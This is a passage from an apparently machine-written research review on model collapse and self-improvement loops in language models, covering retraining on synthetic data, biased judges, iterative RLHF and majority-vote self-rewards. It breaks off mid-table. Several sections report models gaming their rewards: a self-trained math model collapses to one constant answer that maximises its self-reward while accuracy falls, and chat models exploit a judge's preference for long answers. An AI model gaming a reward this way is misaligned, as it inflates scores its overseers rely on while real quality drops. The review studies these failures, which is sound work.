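Developers don't usually delete their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this undermines the prediction of collapse. They point out that Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, and that such datasets were presumably accumulating both human and machine text.

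To test the difference, they trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a dataset of the same size. In one version they replaced the previous data with this dataset, and in the other they kept both. The table shows the loss on test stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data added |
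|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

After ten generations of replacement, the smallest model's loss was 2.91, which means its perplexity had risen from about 6 to 18. The smaller amount of training data explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow as large as the accumulated one, the fourth model's loss was still 2.18. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours probable tokens, made replacement far worse, with a loss of 9.85 after ten generations. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the decline in OPT-125m.

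GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories, so the text that protected these models came from outside the loop, but not from people.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear regression, in which each model fits a line to labels that the previous model produced with some added noise. If $E_1$ is the error of the first model, the error of the $k$th is

$$E_k^{\text{replace}}=k\,E_1,\qquad E_k^{\text{add}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac1{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

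When data accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $E_1/i^2$ to the squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is $100E_1$ if each batch replaces the last and about $1.63E_1$ if the batches accumulate.

In this theory the damage is limited, but the first model, which learned only from real data, remains the best of the series. The language models did improve slightly when data accumulated, perhaps because the larger datasets gave them more training steps. In an experiment with images of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images.

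### The harm from a fixed share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reply that mixing real and synthetic data leaves permanent damage. They also study regression, but in their version a share $p$ of the training examples comes from a synthetic source whose labels follow a slightly wrong rule. The test error then has three parts:

$$E_{\text{test}}\simeq B+V+\zeta,\qquad \zeta\simeq p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta\ \text{ when data are plentiful}$$

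$B$ is the usual error from a model that is too simple, and $V$ is the usual error from noise in a finite sample. The new term $\zeta$ depends on the share of synthetic data and on the mismatch between the two rules, which $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures. More data of the same mixture reduces $V$ but leaves $\zeta$ unchanged. According to Dohmatob and colleagues, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse in this sense.

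A small share of synthetic data does eventually stop progress, but at a very low error unless the synthetic data are badly wrong. If the mismatch and the label noise both equal one, 1% synthetic data produces an error floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary sampling error falls to that level only at about 10,000 examples per parameter. At 50% synthetic data, the floor is 0.25, and five examples per parameter are enough to reach it.

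The two groups also define collapse differently, so both results can be true. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean error that stops falling as the dataset grows. *Position* (2025) found eight definitions in use and argued that developers' ordinary practice of keeping old data and improving its quality avoids the most widely publicized kinds of collapse.

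For Gaussians at least, Turgeman and Tirer come close to settling the question. In their process every round adds a batch that mixes fresh real samples with samples from the current model. The fitting procedure keeps all the data and can't tell the two kinds apart. If $r_t$ is the real share of batch $t$ and $w_t$ is that batch's share of all the data so far, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

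$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t=\infty$$

Any fixed share of real data satisfies this, even 1%. With batches of equal size, the share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A rate of $1/\log t$ is slow enough, but $1/\sqrt t$ is too fast. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, however, and becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

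Without new real data, the estimates never reach the true values, but the error stays small if the original data remains in the training pool. With 100 original samples, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value. When each generation discarded the previous generation's data, the variance in the same kind of fit fell to 37% of the true value after 100 generations.

These results don't contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, because the synthetic data there come from a source with a fixed flaw. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, the source is the current model, and fresh real data keep correcting it. A preference loop with a fixed judge resembles the *Strong Model Collapse* setup in this respect. If PairRM is biased toward long answers, the bias is present in every round, and more prompts won't remove it.

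Studies of larger models have mostly covered a single round. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that training on machine-rephrased text mixed with natural text did no harm at foreseeable scales, whereas textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse. The effect therefore depends on the kind of synthetic text as well as its share. Rephrased text also still gets its content from outside, because it starts from a document that somebody else wrote.

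### What selection changes

Preference loops look vulnerable when they discard old data. SPPO trained each round only on new pairs, which is closer to replacing data than to adding to it. But each round started from the previous round's weights, so the model kept much of what it had learned earlier. DICE, which used DPO's implicit rewards, gained more when half of its training pairs came from the original preference data, as one would expect if replacing old data is harmful.

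The larger difference is whether a checker filters the answers before training. Suppose a model gets some yes-or-no questions right and others wrong, and a checker keeps right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The kept answers are more accurate than the originals whenever $a$ exceeds $b$, so any checker that does better than chance improves the data.

It takes more than that for the next model to learn the right answers. With plenty of data, a model can average out random errors and learn whichever answer is more common among those the checker kept. The right answer is the more common one if

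$$e<\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With no checker, right and wrong answers are kept at the same rate, so the model must start out right more than half the time. A checker that keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones raises the tolerable error rate from 50% to 67%. Below that threshold, the trained model can become more accurate than its training data, but above it the model learns the wrong answer. In 2024, Yunzhen Feng and others derived a threshold of this kind for simple classifiers. Dohmatob and colleagues wrote the same year that nobody had yet rigorously studied how well filtering prevents collapse.

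The calculation assumes that the checker's errors are random. If a judge systematically prefers confident wrong answers on some prompts, $b$ is greater than $a$ on those prompts, and the judge makes that part of the data worse even if its overall accuracy is good. A judge's average agreement with people, such as PairRM's 59%, doesn't show how its errors are distributed.

Selecting answers reduces the variance in their quality, even if the judge is perfectly accurate. Suppose answer quality follows a Gaussian, and each round draws answers in pairs, keeps the better of each pair and refits the Gaussian. With unlimited samples, each round raises the mean by 0.56 of the current standard deviation and cuts the variance by 32%. After ten rounds, the mean is 2.8 of the original standard deviations higher, but only 2% of the variance remains. However many rounds follow, the mean never rises more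 than about 3.2 original standard deviations above its starting point.

Adding real data changes both results. If half of every training set consists of the original answers, the mean settles at about 0.7 standard deviations above where it began. The variance settles at about one and a half times its original level, because the training set mixes the original answers with better ones. This preserves the spread but gives up most of the improvement. In 2024 Damien Ferbach and others proved more generally that when models retrain on curated samples, the expected reward rises and its variance shrinks, unless real data keep entering the training set.

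A preference loop doesn't copy its winners this exactly, and its KL penalty limits how far the model shifts in each round. Still, the example shows that the same selection can produce both the gain and the narrowing, so a rising win rate doesn't rule out losses.

### Self-training with larger models

The collapse experiments described so far used very small language models, while most reports of self-improvement came from larger ones. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) investigated whether model size explained these conflicting results. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models with published pretraining text, so they could measure perplexity on the original corpus.

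In each round, a model wrote one billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It wrote each text with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the original corpus as a prompt. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on prompt length, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the larger.

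The only clear improvement was in the larger model's perplexity, which fell to 9.3 after one round without an opening. Its benchmark average dropped in the same round, and its perplexity then rose. Filtering didn't produce a gain either. The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter model write three times as much text and kept either the lowest-, middle- or highest-perplexity third. After one round, its average was between 59.5 and 59.9, no better than at the start.

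Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, which is a strong term for a loss of one or two points, though they ran only three rounds. To check that the training settings weren't at fault, they trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text. With text from the corpus for OLMo-2's second stage of pretraining, the smaller model improved to 60.6. The larger one stayed at 65.3, whereas training on its own text had lowered it to 64.5.

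Their measure of variety had no consistent relation to benchmark scores. But GPT-4o rated the original corpus above the model's text in at least 77% of comparisons, and did so more often in later rounds. They conclude that poor quality did more damage than lost variety. They argue that successes reported elsewhere probably depend on human-designed pipelines that bring "external intelligence" into the loop.

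### Does the explanation fit preference tuning?

Nakamura and colleagues didn't test preference tuning, but their explanation fits much of the evidence on it. SPPO got outside information from PairRM, the mathematics loops got it from known answers, and Yuan and colleagues' self-judge got it from training on gradings that matched human rankings. In the CREAM experiments, Llama-2 gained far more from an outside reward model than from self-rewarding.

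An outside judge isn't sufficient, however. With the same judge and prompts as SPPO, the IPO loop got worse after its first round.

Models can also improve without outside judgments of their answers. Zhang and colleagues' code models improved after training on their own unchecked solutions, and Huang and colleagues improved a small model's mathematics by selecting the responses to which it already assigned the highest probability. People chose the sampling settings and checkpoints in those experiments, but if such choices count as external intelligence, it is hard to imagine an experiment that could count against the explanation. The explanation is more useful as a claim about information. A model can learn to use its existing knowledge more reliably without help, but it needs an outside source to learn a fact it never had or a preference it can't infer.

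Perplexity on the original corpus is also a poor test of a chat model. Preference tuning moves a model away from typical web text by design, so a better assistant may well predict web pages less accurately. Benchmark accuracy is easier to apply to chat models, and it gives the pessimistic view some support, since Wu and colleagues' DPO loop made their model worse at grade-school arithmetic.

A direct test would run the same preference loop twice, for ten or more rounds each time, once with new human comparisons in every round and once with only the original set. If the second run did as well as the first, the case that the loop needs continuing outside information would be much weaker.

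### What developers report

Meta's 2024 report on the Llama 3 models describes a process close to the first version. Meta trained its chat models in six rounds, and in each round it collected new human preference data on answers from its latest models. The models also trained on their own answers, with a reward model picking the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt. Meta paid for new preference data every round, which suggests it didn't expect the old data to stay sufficient as the answers changed.

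The same report contains a more direct result about code. Meta's smaller models improved when they trained on data from its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, but training the largest model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. Meta responded by running the generated programs and using the results to check whether they were correct.

Later reports describe other ways to bring in outside information. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 reasoning model in early 2025 largely with answers that a program could check. It then sampled solutions from a partly trained version, kept about 600,000 after filtering, and fine-tuned its base model on these and about 200,000 examples of other tasks. The model wrote most of the answers itself, and the outside information came from the checks on them.

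Developers of pretraining data also use models to select text that people wrote. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on a Llama 3 model's ratings of educational value. The model's judgment shapes the data, but the pages bring in information that the model may never have had.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes the closest example to a self-judging loop. The model ranked its own answers to open-ended requests, while Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that had checkable answers. These results gave the judge ongoing outside correction, but it is much harder to verify whether skill at judging checkable tasks carries over to judging open-ended writing, such as a condolence letter.

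## Does the judge's score keep tracking quality?

Both optimistic views depend on the judge's score rising only when answers improve. SPPO and the self-rewarding loops stopped after two to four rounds, which is too early to tell whether the score keeps tracking quality. In mathematics and programming, researchers have trained models for hundreds of steps and compared the score with known answers during training. Many of those models improved quickly and then collapsed.

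Training can go wrong in three ways. The judge may have a bias, such as one toward long answers, that training exploits. A self-judge changes along with the model, so its errors can grow during training. Training can also damage a model even when every reward is correct. The judge's score helps distinguish this third failure from the first two, because it falls along with quality in the third but keeps rising while quality falls in the others.

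### A bias that training exploits

Answer length shows how a small bias can build up. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 60,000 pairs, with PairRM as the judge, to train the same Mistral model that SPPO used, and varied which model wrote the responses. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when it learned from other models' responses and 2,198 when it learned from its own. Training on its own responses also gave a much higher raw win rate (25.2% against 16.4%), but controlling for length narrowed the gap to 23.7% against 20.8%. When they split the training into several rounds, performance improved further and the answers grew even longer.

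PairRM ranked both sets of responses, so its preference for long answers can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues suspect that a model's own responses are too similar. The winner and loser of a pair had an average similarity of 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 when other models did, where 1 means identical. Similar responses are hard to rank, but the DPO loss still pushes their probabilities apart.

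Pairs of answers close in quality are risky because a judge's bias can be too small to notice in one pair but still add up over many. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Over 20,000 such pairs, it would pick the longer answer about 11,000 times and the shorter about 9,000 times. Random errors cancel out over that many pairs, but the preference for length doesn't, so the next round starts from longer answers.

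Their remedy changes the loss so that it also takes account of the old policy's preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad s=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

The terms $s_\theta$ and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, under the policy being trained and the reference policy respectively. With $\alpha=0$ this is the DPO loss, which gives every pair a weight of one half at the start of a round. With $\alpha$ above zero, a pair gets more weight if the reference policy already favoured the judge's winner. Long answers usually have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.38 if the winner is long and its log-probability is 25 below the loser's, and rises to 0.62 if the winner's is 25 above. The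 full AIPO method also includes a term that directly raises the winner's probability.

With Llama-3-8B, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, and its answers were slightly shorter. On Arena-Hard the two methods tied. With Mistral-7B, AIPO was only about one point better than SPPO after length control, and its answers were longer, averaging 2,423 characters compared with 2,163. AIPO therefore reduces length growth more reliably on Llama-3-8B, the stronger model. It also uses the old policy to check the judge's preferences, so it can't correct a bias that the two share.

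### Retraining the judge

Developers can also respond to a biased judge by retraining it as the model's answers change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. Iterative RLHF repeats both steps, as Meta did in its six rounds for Llama 3. The new labels show which answers the old reward model overrated. In simulations of this process, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi found in 2025 that over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round. The gains also shrank, and policies that had already exploited an early reward model often failed to recover.

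*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how retraining a reward model can reinforce its original errors, a result the paper calls alignment collapse. The policy writes the answers on which the next reward model will train, so it influences how its later answers will be scored. Standard training doesn't account for that influence. It moves the policy towards whatever the current reward model overrates, and the next reward model then learns mainly from answers of that kind.

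A policy that took its influence into account would maximize a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;\mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would change if its training gave slightly more weight to this answer, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. Their product estimates how much training the reward model on the answer would raise or lower the policy's future scores.

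Computing this product exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only the answer's effect on its own score. If the reward model learns the true quality $U$ by least squares, that effect is proportional to

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If an answer is worth 5 and the reward model gives it 8, the answer gets a penalty, because further training would pull its score down. If the reward model gives it 3, the answer gets a bonus. Developers don't know the true quality of a new answer, so another version, called lookahead, compares the latest two versions of the reward model. If an answer's score has just dropped from 8 to 7, the reward model had probably overrated it and may still do so.

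The approximation is safer than the exact formula in one way, because it guarantees a penalty for every overrated answer. Under the exact formula, a policy that fully maximized its future scores could gain by writing answers that trained the reward model to overrate the rest of its output.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea without a language model. A policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where true quality had a single peak, and a small neural network served as the reward model. Standard training approached the peak and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The correction used the true quality, which a real developer wouldn't have. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger model substantially improved standard training. A better judge may therefore provide some of the correction's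 benefit.

In the language-model test, a one-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen model of the same size supplied the reward model's training labels in place of people. Another language model then judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions. The version that used the frozen model to help choose answers beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256. Standard training didn't have that help, so this result doesn't isolate the value of foresight. Lookahead offers a fairer comparison with standard training, and it won 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The comparison shows that standard training's final policy was somewhat worse, but not that it had collapsed.

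### A self-judge that drifts with the model

In iterative RLHF, new labels can correct the reward model, but a self-judge may have no such correction. The clearest long-run evidence comes from a simple kind of self-judging, a majority vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct, with no check from outside the model. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. Each training step was a complete round of sampling solutions to 16 problems, scoring them and updating the model.

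Shafayat and colleagues trained on three sets of problems and tested on competition problems from outside them. At its best, training with majority voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. It matched reinforcement learning with the true answers on two of the training sets. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, it kept pace at first. Accuracy then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, before collapsing, at roughly three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached.

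Accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had finished its first pass through the set. As accuracy fell, both the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH, an easier set, produced a similar collapse after more than two passes.

A constant answer is in fact an optimal strategy under this reward. Let $p_a(x)$ be the probability that the model's final answer to problem $x$ is $a$, and let $a^*(x)$ be the correct answer. With many samples per problem,

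$$\text{average reward}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a p_a(x)\Big],\qquad \text{accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_{a^*(x)}(x)\big]$$

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same problem. A model that answered "7" to every problem would therefore get the same reward as one that solved every problem correctly.

Suppose that 14 of the 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 12, ten give the correct answer, 15, and the other eight give various other answers. The average reward is 44%. If training makes the model answer 12 every time, the reward rises to 100% while accuracy on that problem falls from 31% to zero. Answering 7 every time would also bring the reward to 100%, and doing so on all 17,398 problems is much easier than learning to solve them. The KL penalty did little to discourage this shortcut because its coefficient was only 0.001. With that coefficient,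 a divergence of 100 subtracts 0.1 from the reward, while perfect agreement on the example problem adds 0.56.

### How general is the collapse?

Majority voting is one of several rewards that a model can compute from its own output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards, which measured either agreement among answers or the model's confidence. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The study varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and KL penalty for each reward. With nearly every setting, the model improved and then got worse. The most stable runs lasted about 1,000 steps.

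The damage depended on the reward. When models were rewarded for the probability of their answers, the answers tended to become very short. When they were rewarded for low uncertainty about each token, they often padded their answers with repeated tokens. Both changes increase measured confidence without improving the reasoning.

He et al. explain the early gains as sharpening. With a majority-vote reward, each exact KL-penalized update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. They prove that the policy eventually gives only the answer that had the majority at the start. They therefore expect training to succeed when the answers the model initially favors tend to be correct, and to fail when they don't.

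The theorem alone doesn't explain why a model would collapse into giving the same answer to every problem. Suppose a model answers each problem correctly 40% of the time, and the correct answer is the most common one on six problems out of ten. Sharpening would raise accuracy from 40% to 60% and hold it there. The theorem assumes that each problem's most common answer never changes, but some of them must change before one answer can take over every problem. Sharpening explains why gains stop, but accuracy can then fall much further because the most common answers, which serve as training labels, change.

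He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident but never changed whether choosing the most likely token at each step led to the correct answer. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Sharpening the model on a problem it got wrong could still improve its results on other problems.

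Collapse depended on the number of problems in the training set. With majority voting and 600 training steps in every run, sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more consistently did. Each run processed 19,200 problems, counting repeats, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only slightly more than once in the largest, which had 16,384. Repetition therefore can't have caused the collapse. A likely reason is that a model can settle on a separate answer for each of 32 problems, but with thousands of new ones a general habit is easier to learn.

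He et al. propose testing a model by how many training steps it takes to collapse. A later collapse suggests that the model's confidence tracks correctness better, and they report that the collapse step predicts how well the model will respond to reinforcement learning.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) breaks the reward's errors down further. It measures their size, whether they mostly score wrong answers too high or right ones too low, and how closely the reward follows the model's own confidence. A majority-vote reward has no error when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, the error equals the majority's share of the answers plus the correct answer's share, because both groups get the wrong reward. If 60% of solutions agree on a wrong answer and 20% are correct, the average error is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

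A softer reward gives each answer a score equal to its share of the votes. If the remaining 20% of solutions agree on another wrong answer, the average error falls to 0.56. But the softer reward also gives correct answers too little reward. If the 60% majority were right and two wrong answers had 20% each, the softer reward would have an average error of 0.32, while majority voting would have none.

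Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and altered correct rewards in controlled ways to separate these causes. Larger errors in the reward slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers too much did more damage than rewarding right answers too little. This is a problem for any reward based on confidence, because it most over-rewards the wrong answers that the model gives most often.

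### Collapse under a correct reward

A more accurate judge would not fully solve the problem. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a collapse without a faulty judge. Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems using REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded responses more probable. The grader ran each solution and awarded 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't.

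In one 200-step diagnostic run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell nearly to zero by the end. The grader's score fell as well, so this was not reward hacking. Lin argues that continued training narrowed the model to brittle patterns that had earned rewards early on and overwrote its broader programming ability. Restarting from step 50 ended at 81% after 20 more steps, while restarting from step 150 ended at zero.

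A stronger KL penalty may not fix this. Lin tried two penalties over three consecutive stages of 50 steps. Success rates peaked at 94% or higher in every stage, but most were far lower by the end.

| Setting | End of stage 1 | End of stage 2 | End of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Fixed penalty | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Increasing penalty | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Lin concludes that the penalty made recovery harder because it kept the model close to the damaged version from the end of the previous stage. With so few stages, the ranking of the three settings means little, but neither penalty prevented the first collapse. A fairer test of the penalty would keep the original model as the reference throughout.

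The main experiments used ten stages of 20 steps, with five random seeds for each of two model sizes. The declines were smaller than in the diagnostic run. Under REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate within a stage peaked at 34% on average and fell to 17% by the end. GRPO, a related method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, had nearly the same drop, 16.5 points compared with 17.6 for REINFORCE. But GRPO preserved more of the gains between stages and finished with a success rate of 20.7%, compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE.

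Noise could account for much of the 17-point gap between the peak and the last reading, because the peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy readings. If a model's true success rate never changed and the readings had a standard deviation of nine points, the highest of 20 would still exceed the last by about 17 points on average. Noise can't explain the near-zero results as easily.

Lin's tests also gave conflicting results on how much damage remained. On one set of held-out Python problems, five stages of training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 25.0% to 12.3%, compared with 37.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model without this training. On a different set, the smaller model scored 41.5% after five stages, above the larger model's 34.2%.

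In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, training on true answers kept improving the model after majority voting had failed, so collapse isn't inevitable when the reward is correct. Lin used a basic training rule and only 50 training problems per stage, either of which could have made collapse more likely. Lin's results show that a correct reward doesn't always prevent collapse, but they don't show how often it fails to.

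### Remedies and where their information comes from

A small labelled set can prevent much of the damage. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point. Stopping this way uses very little outside information, since choosing one of 64 saved versions of a model takes only six bits, but it can't improve the model beyond its peak.

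Early stopping guided by the code grader also helped in Lin's experiments. The rule set each stage's length according to when the previous stage had peaked and carried the best version forward. With REINFORCE, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%, though the higher figure comes from only three seeds. With GRPO, it improved two of three runs, but the third fell from about 33% after nine stages to zero at the end of the tenth.

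In another version of the majority-vote experiment, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and used those stored answers as labels throughout training. These labels bring in no outside information, yet performance was similar to that of the usual method, and training was much more stable. A constant answer no longer earns much, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem. However, mistakes in the stored answers never get corrected. The result still counts somewhat against Yuan and colleagues' argument that a judge should improve with the model, since updating the labels in this experiment brought little benefit and made training less stable.

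Easier prompts also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, majority voting improved the model through three passes without collapsing and performed about as well as training on true answers for the full set. Choosing the easy problems by using the known answers worked, and so did choosing them by the size of the majority alone, which requires no outside information. The majority is more often right on easy problems, so training reinforces fewer confident mistakes.

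Tan and colleagues replaced the single model with an ensemble, a group of models that vote. Their method also gives less weight to uncertain votes and merges the group into one model at the end. They report that it beat the best method using one model's own rewards by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true answers. An ensemble can correct mistakes that only some of its models make. If three models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only 22% of the time, but voting doesn't help if all three make the same mistakes. Unless some of the models learned from different sources, the ensemble only makes better use of what they already know.

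Refreshing the judge brings in outside information only if the new labels come from outside the loop. Meta got them from people, and Gauthier and colleagues got them from a frozen model. The lookahead correction changes how the policy uses the reward model, but it still depends on those labels. Automatic checks are another source of outside information. Early evidence from He and colleagues suggests that rewards based on checking solutions could avoid the usual rise and fall when checking is easier than solving.

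KL penalties, GRPO and the AIPO loss change how training uses the judge's verdicts, but they don't improve the verdicts. They may delay a collapse or keep answers shorter. But if the judge scores confident mistakes higher on some prompts, identifying those mistakes requires information from a source other than the judge.

### How much carries over to chat?

Bias exploitation applies most directly to chat models because researchers have already observed it in chat. Shen and colleagues observed the length growth on chat prompts. In Wu and colleagues' IPO loop, PairRM's score rose between rounds while the length-controlled win rate fell.

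The majority-vote results are harder to apply to chat models, because open-ended responses such as condolence letters have no common final answer to count. A judge that reads the request should also give a poor grade to an off-topic response, so a chat model is less likely to collapse into one response for every prompt. It could instead learn one style that earns high grades on almost every prompt, such as long, tidy and reassuring answers. The judge trained with a meta-judge showed a related weakness when its grades bunched near the top of the scale.

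In chat, an outside judge improves results only if it adds information about which answers people prefer. In a single round of training, Shen and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the same model's answers. Training on PairRM's rankings gave a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 21.0% for the model's own rankings and 20.5% for those of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger outside chat model. PairRM had been trained on many human comparisons, whereas Mixtral was a general chat model following grading instructions.

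Most chat loops may also have been too short to reveal a collapse. Shen and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, which is about 78 updates per round, or 235 over three rounds. The majority-vote model on DAPO didn't peak until after 400 to 600 updates. Updates under different training methods aren't equivalent, so this comparison doesn't predict when a chat model would fail. But steady gains over three rounds are weak evidence about what would happen after ten.

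Lin's result is the least certain to transfer, because the experiments used neither DPO nor conversations scored by a judge. In Wu and colleagues' DPO loop, arithmetic declined while PairRM's score kept rising, so that decline looks different.

Early stopping would also be more expensive in chat. A set of 174 problems with known answers costs almost nothing to reuse at every checkpoint. Human raters need about 400 comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split by two standard errors, and they have to make new comparisons for each version of the model. A model judge would be cheaper, but if it shares the training judge's biases, it could miss when the answers start to get worse.

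## Do the answers become less varied?

A win rate is based on one answer per prompt. If a model started writing the same good wedding toast for every couple, its score wouldn't change. To detect a loss of variety, researchers have to sample many answers to each prompt and measure how different they are. The result depends heavily on what they count as different.

### Measures of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguished variety among answers to one prompt from variety across prompts. They sampled $K=16$ answers to each of $N=500$ prompts and applied a score $D$, which rates how different a set of texts is:

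$$V_{\text{per prompt}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}),\qquad V_{\text{across prompts}}=D(y_{1,1},y_{2,1},\dots,y_{N,1})$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$th answer to prompt $i$. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has no variety per prompt, but its answers can still vary a lot across prompts. If it also starts every answer with the same reassurance and ends it with the same kind of list, it loses variety across prompts too.

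Kirk and colleagues used three versions of $D$. One counts distinct runs of one to five words and corrects for length. The semantic version turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between vectors. The logical version uses a classifier to check whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other.

Token entropy, $-\sum p\log p$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it splits probability evenly between two tokens. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

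Another approach estimates how many distinct answers, or distinct correct solutions, a set contains. The Vendi score does this from the similarities between answers. If 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas, the score is 2. If 15 share one idea and the other answer uses the second, the score is about 1.3.

These measures can disagree. Suppose that before training, four answers about the wine-stained jumper recommend vinegar, salt, sparkling water and a dry cleaner. After training, all four recommend vinegar in different words. Semantic distance falls, but the count of distinct phrases may stay the same or rise. Token entropy may also stay the same, because the model still chooses among "dab", "blot" and "soak".

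In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found the same split in Olmo 3, a family of open models. On story prompts, the wording measure rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Variety over repeated rounds

The most direct evidence from loops comes from *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024), which used problems with known answers. The study first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B separately on the solutions supplied with a dataset. In each later round, the model wrote 50 solutions per problem, which were checked against the known answers. One loop fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and a third alternated between the two methods.

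The table shows Mistral's single-answer accuracy after the initial fine-tuning and at the best round of each loop.

| Test | Start | Fine-tuning loop | DPO loop | Alternating loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
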